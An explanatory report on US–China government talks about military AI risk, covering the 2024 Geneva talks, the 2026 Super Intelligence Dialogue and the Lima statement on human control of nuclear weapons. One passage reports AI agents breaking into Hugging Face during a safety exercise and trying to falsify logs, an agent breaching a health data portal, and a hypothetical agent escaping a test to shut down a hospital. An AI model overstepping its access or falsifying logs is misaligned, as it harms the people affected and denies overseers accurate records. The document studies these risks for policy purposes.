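# US–China government talks on military AI risk since 2025

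## What the talks are about and who conducts them

The United States and China hold government talks on the risks of artificial intelligence, including the risk that military AI starts or worsens a war. The talks began in Geneva on 14 May 2024 (the Geneva talks), lapsed for more than two years and resumed in 2026. In September 2026 the two governments set up what Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, or SI Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, and Beijing speaks of an AI dialogue. They also agreed on an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The next session of the dialogue was due in November, but as of early December neither government appears to have published an account of one. Public statements also do not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China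 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. US officials say that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to keep humans involved in military decisions (the Shenzhen understanding), but no written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two presidents are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

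### What could go wrong

Automated systems can react to each other faster than people can step in, so a clash may grow before anyone decides to escalate. Analysts call this machine-speed escalation. For example, if an American and a Chinese drone shadowed each other near a reef in the South China Sea, and the software on each was set to return any radar lock or shot, the exchange would be over in seconds and the duty officers on both sides would learn of it only afterwards. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants AI in order to act faster than its adversaries. The US defence department is also trying to field AI quickly, which adds to the same risk.

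An accident can also look like an attack. For example, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) could escape a test at an American company and shut down a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese investigators would trace the intrusion to American servers and have to guess whether Washington ordered it. Part of this has already happened. According to a Reuters report relayed by VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to falsify the logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The attempt to falsify logs matters because a foreign government would need accurate logs to tell an accident from a deliberate operation.

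Another risk is bad advice from decision-support systems, software that analyses information or proposes options to a commander, who formally decides. Such a system might misread satellite images and report with great confidence to an American admiral that Chinese ferries are loading troops for a landing on Taiwan. If the admiral then ordered a response, a human would have made the decision, but on false information. War on the Rocks, an American online strategy journal, cites research in which some language models, including China's DeepSeek, leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises. It also mentions a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries in spring 2026, during the US operation against Iran. The evidence for that episode is thin, because the journal gives it only one sentence. Liao, who expects fatal AI mistakes to recur,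 concedes that analysts still lack concrete scenarios for how such an error would start, widen or prolong a war.

The usual proposed remedy is human control, the requirement that a person and not a machine makes a given decision. The two governments have published no shared definition of it, and the admiral's case shows why they need one. The lack of a definition matters most in nuclear command and control, which comprises the people, sensors, computers and links a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (the Lima statement). That commitment covers the final decision, but AI could still be used in early-warning sensors or to draft the president's options. He would then be exercising human control based on the information AI gave him.

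### Confidence-building and arms control

The two governments have so far not agreed to any limits on what either may build. Arms control needs a limit and a way to verify that the other side keeps to it. New START, the last treaty on US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for on-site inspections; it expired in February 2026. This approach suits AI poorly. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model may sort both hospital records and military targets, and a government that shows a rival what its model can do may lose the advantage it hoped to protect. War on the Rocks adds that great powers are unlikely to accept constraints on a technology whose military value they cannot yet judge.

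Washington and Beijing are attempting a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step such as a hotline or a notification meant to reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in 1972 agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea. They did this while building thousands of warheads, so rivalry alone does not rule out such steps.

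Either side can drop a voluntary measure. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, and no one could compel it to resume. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating can become an end in itself. Even so, if a state has set out how it normally behaves, a departure from that behavior can serve as an early warning to its rival. Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that former US officials argue Washington would also learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities through talks. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

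Outsiders learn about these meetings mainly from readouts, the summaries that each government publishes. The two sides' readouts often differ, and sometimes only one exists. China announced the new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May 2026 Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, while Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies involved. A claim that appears in only one readout is weaker evidence of agreement than one that appears in both.

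Unofficial dialogues run alongside the government ones. Diplomats call a meeting Track 1.5 if it mixes officials with outside experts and Track 2 if it has experts only. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, for instance, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao has signed statements on "red lines" for AI together with Western colleagues. Participants in such dialogues cannot commit their governments, but they can work out a shared vocabulary, and they know each other, unlike officials who are starting from nothing.

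### Who speaks for each government

Under Biden, the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy, ran the talks together with the State Department. The NSC's senior director for technology and national security led the US delegation in Geneva with State's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The envoy's post ended with the change of administration. State still has a bureau for arms control, deterrence and stability, whose responsibilities include escalation risk, and Asia Society considers it the natural choice to handle the arms-control side of any AI dialogue.

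Trump put the Treasury in charge of the AI talks. They grew out of the trade negotiations with China, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already leading. Bessent is now the lead American official on relations with China generally, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In a speech on 10 November, he described a dialogue in which the two sides would share methods for testing models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Treasury has little history in AI policy, and Bessent's staff is small. The National Security Council and the State Department are still involved. The council helped the Treasury write the November rule that tightened Chinese access to AI chips, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat with Bessent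 beside Trump in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

China made a similar move. In Geneva the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led for Beijing rather than its Department of Arms Control, which suggests that the ministry treated AI more as a matter of relations with Washington than of weapons. In 2026 the lead passed to He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles finance and trade talks with the United States. He and Bessent chaired the September session, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, which gave 27 November as the date of the next session. China's commerce ministry described the September session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Four days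 later a foreign ministry spokesman offered to keep talking through the "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, as Xinhua reported in *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Beijing had used that name for the Geneva talks, so it is not quite clear whether China sees one dialogue or two.

The Chinese military operates separately from all of this. The Ministry of National Defence handles its contacts with foreigners and briefs the press, but the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the troops. The commission has its own science and technology arm, with teams that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users, so the PLA can form its view of AI without relying on the diplomats. Asia Society judges that the foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the PLA or the security ministries.

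Technical experts have an uncertain place on both sides. The US government's largest group of experts in testing advanced models works at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center works with AI companies through voluntary agreements and cannot stop a model's release. In April 2026, the White House removed the center's new head after four days. The closest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does no testing itself, though several of its members do. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and thinks it may be a more immediate obstacle to the talks than mistrust.

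### Whether the armed forces are in the room

Neither Bessent nor He commands troops, and neither Global Times nor 聯合新聞網 mentions a defence official at the September session. The two militaries meet separately. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Naval and air officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with the Shenzhen summit, to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. The published agendas cover miscalculation and unsafe encounters and do not mention AI. The militaries are also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but differing views within the US administration have slowed it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

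So the armed forces appear to be absent from the AI talks, and their own talks don't have AI on the announced agenda. This matters a good deal for military AI, though it may not matter much for a rogue agent in a hospital network, where civilian agencies and companies would hold most of the facts. A promise of human control has to be carried out through targeting procedures, contracts for new weapons and officer training, which the armed forces largely write. In an emergency, the unit that operates a drone is the first to know whether it malfunctioned. A Treasury official would have to get that answer from the Pentagon while his Chinese counterpart asked the Central Military Commission, and an incident that affected nuclear command and control might leave them very little time.

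The present arrangement has some advantages. Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, which matters more than technical rank in both capitals, and Xi, as chairman of the military commission, can order the PLA to comply with what he has agreed. Generals are also secretive by profession, and a dialogue that waited for them might never have started. But someone still has to write into that order what officers must do differently, and negotiators from the finance side are poorly placed to do so. Holding the AI talks under the trade consultations is also risky, because the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027 and a quarrel over tariffs or chips could end the AI dialogue too.

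### Timeline

Trump's announcement of 20 November in the table comes from WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi, meeting near San Francisco, agree to hold government talks on AI | White House readout |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva talks | Asia Society |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima statement | Asia Society |
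| October 2025 | Trump and Xi reach a trade truce in Busan, South Korea | Sky News Arabia |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to new AI talks | Chow |
| 28–29 May 2026 | Military maritime safety working group meets in Hawaii | Global Times |
| September 2026 | Bessent and He hold the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations | Global Times |
| Late September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree on the SI Dialogue and the incident channel | VOA |
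| 2–3 November 2026 | Military working group on crisis communication meets in Washington | Global Times |
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent sets out aims for the SI Dialogue in New York | The Straits Times |
| 18–20 November 2026 | Military maritime safety talks in Shanghai | Global Times |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, then hold a three-way summit with Vladimir Putin | Global Times |
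| 20 November 2026 | Bessent makes the Shenzhen understanding public on CNBC | Mint |
| 20 November 2026 | Trump announces "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi, without details | WGCU |
| 27 November 2026 | Reported date for the next AI dialogue | 聯合新聞網 |
| 1 December 2026 | Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, says Washington seeks "strategic stability" with China | The Korea Times |
| 14–15 December 2026 | Trump and Xi due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami | Sky News Arabia |

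## The Geneva talks of May 2024 and the two years without a second round

### The San Francisco mandate

The Geneva talks go back to the summit that Biden and Xi held at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. Days before the summit, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* (Patrick, Magnier and Wang, South China Morning Post) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the presidents would pledge to ban AI from autonomous weapons such as drones and from the control of nuclear warheads. The summit produced no such pledge, and on the eve of the Geneva talks The Washington Times (2024) noted that none had yet emerged.

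The nuclear half of that story had some basis. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, said before the summit that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command and control, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023). Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* judges Beijing's response to have been negative or at least very cautious, perhaps because the idea came from Washington and the United States would have conceded nothing new by agreeing to it. Washington was also struggling to win support for the idea elsewhere. That same week, a State Department official explained that the United States had dropped a nuclear clause from its own voluntary declaration on military AI because the clause might have kept other states from endorsing it.

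The part about drones looks weaker. The American declaration did not rule out a wide range of autonomous weapons, and Breaking Defense saw no sign that either government would accept a binding limit. The forecast in Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* was closer to what happened.

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which says the two presidents agreed that their governments should hold talks on "the risks of advanced AI systems" and on how to make AI safer. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) says they agreed to strengthen "dialogue and cooperation", and gives AI talks and a working group on illegal drugs as examples. It does not connect AI with risk or safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think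 tank, noted at the time that the Chinese wording was vaguer. Neither government named a date, a venue or a list of topics.

AI was a small part of the summit. Breaking Defense's *Still ways to go before mil-to-mil talks with China restart* (2023) quotes an NSC official as saying that Biden "just very briefly touched on AI". The leaders also agreed to resume contacts between their armed forces, but both readouts list those contacts separately from the AI talks. So the two governments had separated AI from the military channels before anyone chose a delegation.

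### The meeting in Geneva

Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, agreed to the meeting five months later, during talks in Beijing in April 2024, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024). US officials then lowered expectations on a press call. They wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and sought no particular "deliverables", Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reported. They ruled out joint research and said that American "technology protection policies", which include the limits on chip exports, were not up for negotiation. Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (2024) added that the two sides would discuss how each defines "risk" and "safety", and that officials expected no joint statement.

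The delegations met on 14 May, and each government published an account. The White House released the *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The North America department of China's foreign ministry posted the Chinese account on its WeChat blog, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
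| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads of the US side | Tarun Chhabra (NSC) and Seth Center (State Department) | The same two |
| Head of the Chinese side | Not named | Yang Tao, director-general for North American and Oceanian affairs at the foreign ministry |
| US agencies | White House, State, Commerce | NSC, State, Commerce |
| Chinese agencies | Foreign ministry, science ministry, industry ministry, Cyberspace Administration, National Development and Reform Commission, Communist Party's foreign affairs office | The same six |
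| Complaint | "Misuse of AI", including by China | US "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| International rules | Global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A framework with the United Nations in the leading role |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the leaders agreed in San Francisco |

The American summary left out Beijing's protest against export controls, and the Chinese summary left out Washington's accusation that China was misusing AI. Beijing's own English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), is harsher than the Geopolitechs translation and refers to US "repression".

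The meeting produced no decisions or joint text, as China-US Focus (2024) confirmed. The two sides did agree, in general terms, that AI brings both opportunities and risks. A commentary in Geopolitechs called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but considered it a success that the two governments could discuss AI calmly at all.

Neither readout lists a defence ministry. This is good evidence that neither country's defence ministry took part, because the two governments disagreed about much else but published matching lists of participating agencies. The lists name agencies, not people, so an officer on loan to the NSC staff could have attended without appearing in either, though not as a representative of the Pentagon. The two militaries were talking separately. Their top generals had spoken by telephone in December 2023, and the Pentagon had hosted a Chinese delegation the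 following month, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024).

### Whether military AI was the focus

Accounts of the agenda conflict. Most describe a general discussion of risk and governance, but *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) states that the meeting "focused on AI military applications". The paper was written for the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank.

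The readouts support the more general description. Neither contains the words "military", "weapon" or "nuclear". The delegates may still have raised the subject, since governments often leave the most sensitive items out of a summary, and the Americans had announced that they would raise it. Nextgov reported from the press call that the delegates would discuss the roles AI can play in military and national security affairs, and Radio Free Asia reported that the US side would voice concern about the Chinese military's growing interest in AI. But when reporters asked whether nuclear weapons would take priority, an official answered that he expected "a discussion of the full range of risks", according to BusinessLIVE.

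What Washington called "misuse" may also have included military AI. Geopolitechs took the word to refer to surveillance, disinformation and human rights, but on the press call the official had complained about Chinese use of AI in the "civilian as well as military" sectors.

Most likely, then, the Americans raised military uses as one concern among several. The claim that military uses were the focus goes beyond anything either government published. It is also hard to reconcile with the absence of both defence ministries and with the rest of MacCarthy and Schonander's account, in which the discussion drifted into politics and trade. A week after the meeting, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, proposed human control over nuclear weapons as a topic for future rounds, which would be odd if the Geneva talks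 had already focused on it.

### Why the two sides talked past each other

The usual explanation for why the talks achieved little is that the two governments sent different kinds of experts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that the US side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander say much the same and conclude that both governments should now pair senior officials with technical experts.

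The agency lists only partly support this. Yang Tao was a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States, but the foreign ministry and the party's foreign affairs office were only two of the six Chinese bodies in Geneva. The other four deal with science, industry, economic planning and the internet, and one of them, the Cyberspace Administration, is among China's main regulators of AI. Chhabra and Center were policy officials who specialised in technology, and nothing in their titles suggests that they tested models themselves. The lists don't show whom each agency sent, so the mismatch is clear only for the leaders of the two delegations. The science ministry, for example, could have sent a computer scientist or someone from its international office.

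There is better evidence that the two sides had different aims. Before the San Francisco summit, the China analyst Bill Bishop wrote that Beijing wanted an AI working group "to complain about tech controls", Semafor reported. At the summit, Xi objected to export controls. On the eve of the Geneva talks, US officials said the subject was closed, but the Chinese delegation raised it anyway. Better engineers on the Chinese side might not have changed much, given how far apart the two sides' aims were.

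The experts did not agree on what the problem was either. The Geopolitechs commentary describes several discussions between specialists from both countries that its author attended. The Americans mostly wanted to know whether China took extreme dangers seriously, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon. Most of the Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI. Some thought China was already ahead on regulation, because its companies had to follow binding rules on watermarks and safety evaluations while American companies mostly made voluntary promises. An American request for stricter testing would have sounded to them like a request for China to solve an American problem.

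The same commentary offers a rival explanation, that Beijing valued the talks mainly as a way to support the whole relationship. Its main evidence is that Beijing chose the North America department for the talks over the arms control department, which normally negotiates on global AI governance. The author compares the talks with those on climate change, which the two governments could continue despite disputes over other issues. Xi's remarks in San Francisco also fit this explanation. He described five "pillars" for the relationship and put AI under mutually beneficial cooperation, next to climate change and trade.

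This explanation accounts for more of the record, including the Chinese readout's emphasis on what the leaders had agreed and its omission of any specific danger. It doesn't exclude the other explanation, because Beijing also wants relief from chip controls from the relationship as a whole. A better delegation would fix the problem if the wrong people met in Geneva. But if Beijing cared most about the relationship, the AI talks would tend to stall whenever relations soured and revive when the presidents wanted something to announce, regardless of who attended.

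### The planned second round

On 27 and 28 August 2024, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi near Beijing. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk. Both governments reported plans for a call between theatre commanders, the officers who command forces in a region. Since Washington was evidently willing to announce a firm plan, it may have considered the second round less settled than Beijing did.

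Neither government published a date for a second round, though some later accounts make the plan sound firmer than it was. *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing*, a May 2026 paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, calls the second round "originally scheduled".

It is not known why no second round took place under Biden. Neither government appears to have given a reason, and there is no record of either side refusing a meeting. There was little time, with less than five months between Sullivan's visit and Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. Beijing also had some reason to wait, since a new president might have ignored any understandings reached in the autumn, and the phrase "an appropriate time" allowed it to wait without breaking a promise. When the two presidents issued the Lima statement in November, Xi was already saying that China was ready to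 work with the new administration (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). That is consistent with Beijing waiting for Trump, but any Chinese leader would say the same after an American election.

### An unused channel under Trump

RSIS had warned in May 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. The new administration is not known to have announced in 2025 that the channel was closed, or to have asked for a second round. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the administration as "relatively lukewarm" about the talks and says that the two governments mostly negotiated over chip exports and computing power instead. This is one newsletter's judgment, and it quotes nothing from 2025 in support, but Trump's remarks in May 2026 make it plausible. Around the time of the summit where he agreed to new AI talks, he told Fox News that it was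 "a little hard" to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other".

The two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time in Trump's second term. According to a Fudan University paper, they listed AI among the areas with good prospects for cooperation and committed to promoting it. By this account they did not set a date for talks, and the paper mentions no discussion in Busan of accidents, weapons or human control. The account is also Chinese, and "cooperation" is Beijing's usual word for the subject. The meeting is evidence that the leaders were still open to talking about AI, but hardly evidence that they had restarted talks.

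The two governments left the channel unused but did not abolish it, so talks can resume as soon as both sides want them. Talks that one side has publicly cancelled are harder to restart. In August 2022, China cancelled several series of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and it took the San Francisco summit to restore them. A government that cancels talks in this way has to reverse itself before it can meet again, and it will usually want something in return.

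The channel weakened while it went unused. The American envoy's post was gone, and the Geneva talks had produced no known contact points or rules for urgent messages. If a Chinese drone under software control had begun circling an American destroyer in mid-2025, an American official who wanted to ask whether the software had failed would have had to go through the embassy or the military lines. That would also have been true in June 2024, so the lapse did little damage to existing arrangements. The two governments mainly lost two years in which they could have set up contacts and rules.

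China held its welcome ceremony for Trump in Beijing on 14 May 2026, by coincidence exactly two years after the Geneva meeting. Afterwards a Chinese spokesman said that the leaders had agreed to "launch" a dialogue between the two governments on AI, in the Geopolitechs translation. Beijing had called the Geneva talks the "first meeting" of such a dialogue in 2024, so "resume" might have been the expected word. The wording is weak evidence because it is translated, but it suggests that by then even Beijing saw little left to resume. Delegations did not meet until September, about 28 months after Geneva.

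### What the unofficial dialogues kept alive

Experts from the two countries had been meeting since before the Geneva talks, and they dealt with military AI more directly than the governments did. In one long-running Track 2 dialogue, between Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, participants are compiling a shared glossary. By February 2023, the Chinese side had proposed 64 terms and the American side 42, and they had reached a joint interpretation of 25, according to the center's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*. At their ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality".

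This work is slow, but it addresses a real obstacle. According to Breaking Defense, China tends to define an autonomous weapon as one that has no human oversight and that nobody can switch off. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would fall outside that definition. If the two governments agreed to ban "autonomous weapons" without first defining the term, China could sign and give up almost nothing.

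An unofficial "Track 2" group met in Thailand at about the same time as the Geneva talks. Its American members included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He told DefenseScoop (2024) that Track 2 was meant for candid discussions that countries might not manage at the official level. Neither delegation in Geneva is known to have included anyone who, like Shanahan, had run military AI programmes.

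A third dialogue had members with better political connections. It met by video on 7 August 2024, three weeks before Sullivan's visit to Beijing, according to *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024), a notice from the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs. The Chinese side included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington. Craig Mundie, once Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, led the American side. Such members can get a message to a minister, but there is no public evidence that the meeting influenced what Sullivan and Wang Yi discussed later that month.

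All three meetings took place before Trump returned to office, and the evidence for 2025 is thinner. In September 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) that the number of Track 2 dialogues is growing, and that experts in them and in the International Dialogues on AI Safety already discuss many of the technical questions the governments would face. Xiao's center runs one of these dialogues and so has an interest in their reputation, but Xiao also writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet directly, and that they need assurance that joining such discussions could not make later travel or academic exchanges harder. Xiao therefore suggests meeting online or in third countries.

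## The Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons and its standing since 2025

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit and nine weeks before Biden left office. The Lima statement is a single sentence that appears in two versions, one in the White House readout of the meeting and the other in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024).

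### The two readouts compared

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout (English version) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | The presidents "affirmed" a need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The presidents "stressed" the same need, in the same words |
| AI in general | Address the risks of AI, improve its safety, cooperate internationally, "promote AI for good for all" | Cooperate internationally, "promote AI for good for all" |
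| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing |

The two governments' sentences on nuclear weapons differ by one verb, and the difference hardly matters. Neither sentence mentions AI, although both appear in paragraphs about AI. News agencies added the reference to AI. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) did so in its headline, and Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) used the phrase "human control, instead of AI". Taken literally, the governments' sentence would also count against an automatic launch trigger that uses no AI.

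The Chinese version leaves out risk and safety, as Beijing's readout had after the San Francisco summit, and has no counterpart to the American sentence on military AI. The latter omission is odd because "prudent and responsible" is Beijing's own phrase. China used it in a 2021 position paper at the United Nations and again in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). So Beijing can't have objected to the words themselves. It may not have wanted to record a promise to Washington about its armed forces' use of AI in general, though this is a guess.

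### What the sentence covers

The presidents affirmed a "need" to maintain human control, but they did not commit either country to any action or name a method of verification. The word "maintain" implies that humans are already in control in both countries, so neither government had to admit that anything must change.

SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* points out that states generally accept the principle of human control over nuclear decisions but have not agreed on how to define or apply it. The United States avoids the phrase "human control" for conventional weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons refers instead to "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a State Department advisory board advised against "human control" because it suggests that someone supervises a weapon until it hits. Michael Horowitz, a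 former Pentagon official who helped draft the directive, says the department deliberately uses different standards for conventional and nuclear weapons. Saalman notes that this complicates matters for systems that can serve both roles. For a missile that can carry either type of warhead, the standard would depend on which one is mounted.

The most restrictive words in the Lima statement are "the decision to use". American policy was already broader. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The statement mentions neither informing nor executing, so Washington got Beijing to affirm only part of what the United States had already promised on its own.

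### What it leaves out

Early warning is probably the most important omission. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so its leaders would expect to decide whether to use them only after an attack, and they would depend on sensors to detect one. If a program that sorts radar and satellite data misclassified a salvo of conventional missiles as a nuclear strike, a human would still make the decision, but might have only minutes to question the result.

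The sentence does not cover target selection either. In the United States, Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, nominates and vets targets along with other commands. If software drafted the target list, a president could approve a strike option without anyone having checked why the list included a particular bunker near a Chinese city.

The statement also does not cover AI advice to leaders. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, made the same distinction between advice and decisions in a speech less than three weeks before the Lima meeting. He wanted AI to inform decisions faster, but said that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". By that standard, a program could rank the president's options and recommend one of them.

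Conventional attacks on nuclear command systems are a different kind of gap, because nobody in such an attack decides to use a nuclear weapon. Saalman draws on a report for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute, which concludes that Chinese nuclear orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units. But data from early-warning sensors would go to joint theatre command posts, which also run conventional operations. In a war over Taiwan, an American targeting program might pick out one of these posts because of its radio traffic, and an officer might approve a conventional missile strike on it, perhaps meaning only to disrupt an invasion. Beijing could mistake the loss of warning data for the start of an attack on China's nuclear forces.

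A cyberattack could have the same effect less visibly. If an AI agent built to spy on Chinese military networks got into the links between the commission and a missile brigade, Chinese technicians might be unable to tell whether it was there to read messages or to block a launch order. The Lima statement does not cover such intrusions, and proposals for red lines around nuclear command are an attempt to fill that gap.

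Experts in both countries also worry that AI will find the weapons they rely on for retaliation. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued in 2018 that AI can create danger just by weakening a country's confidence in its ability to strike back, even if it doesn't destroy that ability. They wrote that China and Russia fear American technology for tracking mobile missile launchers, and that leaders under such pressure may feel they must attack first or lose. They suggested remedies including deception and attacks on the enemy's detection devices. A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, raises a similar concern about American submarines. It suggests supplementing them with mobile land-based missiles, the same kind of weapon that Chen and Zhu feared AI would find. Keeping every launch decision under human control on both sides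 would not solve this problem.

### How the statement came about

The idea of seeking a Chinese pledge predates the Geneva talks. In April 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended that Washington publicly affirm its "existing" policy that only humans can authorise nuclear use, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The White House tried to interest Beijing in the idea before the San Francisco summit and got a cautious response at best. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes the eventual agreement as the end of "months of reported resistance". In Lima, Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

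Saalman traces the statement to the Geneva talks, which may have helped, although neither readout from Geneva mentions nuclear weapons.

Washington had obvious reasons to accept the sentence. It required no change to American forces, and it gave Biden, by then a lame duck, a result to show from his last meeting with Xi. The United States Institute of Peace counted it among the meeting's notable outcomes.

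Beijing's reasons are less obvious, but several facts made the sentence easy to accept. China had been telling the United Nations since 2021 that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control. Xi's Central Military Commission has authority over China's nuclear weapons, and a machine that could launch them without the commission would take power away from Xi. The Chinese government publishes few details of its nuclear command system, and the statement did not require it to disclose more.

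The promise not to strike first also gives China less use for automation, since a country that plans to absorb an attack before responding has less need to launch within minutes. But a government that fears an attack on its leaders might still want a system that retaliates by itself once they are dead. A fully automatic version of that system would conflict with the Lima statement, so the statement has some relevance even for a country with China's doctrine.

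None of this explains why Beijing agreed in November 2024 after holding back a year earlier. Perhaps it saw little downside in agreeing to the sentence with a president who was about to leave office, and some benefit in showing his successor that China could make agreements. There is no direct evidence for this.

### Whether either side gave anything up

A sceptic can argue that both governments already believed in human control, and that their diplomats spent a year negotiating only when to announce it. The American commission had called human authorisation existing policy. China had its formula on weapon systems, and nobody has produced evidence that it planned to let a machine launch. The sentence itself refers to "maintaining" control, which suggests that humans already had it.

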